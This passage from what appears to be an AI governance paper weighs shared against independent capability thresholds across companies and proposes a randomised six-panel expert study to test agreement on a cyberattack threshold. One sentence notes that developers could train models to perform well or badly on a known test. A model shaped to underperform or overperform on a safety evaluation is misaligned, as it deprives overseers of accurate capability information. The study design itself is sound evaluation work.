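A common threshold removes disagreement between companies, but it also spreads any mistake to all of them. Suppose five companies set thresholds independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of setting one dangerously high. On average, one company will do so. There is a 67 per cent chance that at least one does, but only a 0.03 per cent chance that all five do. If they share one threshold with the same 20 per cent chance of error, the average is still one, but the chance that all five are wrong rises to 20 per cent.

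Which arrangement is safer depends on how harm occurs. If one dangerous release is enough for a catastrophe, the shared threshold is better, because it reduces the chance of any such release from 67 to 20 per cent. Separate thresholds are better if society can cope with one company's mistake but not with five at once. Real companies read one another's frameworks, so their mistakes are probably less independent than in this example.

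A shared minimum limits the danger if companies keep stricter thresholds of their own, but it could fail if they come to treat the minimum as sufficient. One body's numbers can easily spread. About 90 per cent of the final limits in OSHA's rule were identical to those recommended by a private organisation of industrial hygienists. The court allowed OSHA to rely on outside experts, but still required it to explain why each limit met the law. A company that adopts a common threshold should likewise be able to explain why it is right for its own models.

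The proposed cyber threshold would also make every company depend on the same simulation and its limitations. Developers could train models to perform well or badly on a test they know. Changing the simulation periodically and keeping part of it secret would reduce this problem, but would make results from different years harder to compare.

### A replication for AI thresholds

A replication could begin with cyberattacks, where a repeatable test exists and the evidence is easier to share than instructions for making a weapon. The organisers could recruit 36 experts from lists nominated by developers, government institutes, universities and known critics of the companies. They would sort the experts by specialty and employer, then assign them at random to six panels of six. Each panel should have a different moderator, and no developer's staff should dominate it.

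Six panels would give a much more precise estimate of disagreement than three. If thresholds are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation between panels runs from about half to more than six times the observed value with three panels, and from about 0.6 to 2.5 times with six. Three panels of twelve would need as many experts as six panels of six but would give a less precise estimate of how much panels differ.

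Every panel would receive one evidence file, containing the attack scenario, the test results, what is known about defenders, and the exact safeguards that crossing the threshold would trigger. If the safeguards were left open, experts who imagined different ones might choose different thresholds for that reason alone. Each expert would then privately record three things:

- the success rate on the simulated attack at which the safeguards should begin;
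- how many needless restrictions they would accept to avoid one missed danger;
- the probability that each of, say, twelve unnamed models has reached a written threshold that the organisers supply.

The panels would then discuss the same questions and answer them again. Comparing the private answers with the later ones would show whether discussion made the panels agree more or less. The twelve models should include several near the likely threshold, since every panel would agree about very weak and very strong ones.

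The organisers would publish the plan before the study, and all six panels' results before any panel learned what another had decided. The panels would meet to compare reasons only after the results were published. TERA's teams met between tasks, so nobody can tell how much their results would have differed if they had worked independently. If the panels changed their answers at the joint meeting, the organisers would report the new answers separately.

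The remedy would depend on why the panels disagreed. If they agreed on the probabilities but chose different success rates because they weighed the two errors differently, a public authority would have to choose the weighting. If they weighed the errors alike but judged the same models differently, better tests might help. If most of the disagreement appeared only after discussion, the institution could rely on private ratings or use several small panels.

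Random assignment would not correct a one-sided pool of experts, and any mistake in the evidence file would affect all six panels. The organisers could have people with opposing views check the file before the study begins. They could also give the same task to a second pool recruited by another organisation. At three days per expert, the work would take the first pool 108 expert-days. For biology, Anterola and colleagues describe plans for a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, to develop a standard way of collecting expert estimates. Dividing those experts into separate panels from the start would add a replication without recruiting more people.
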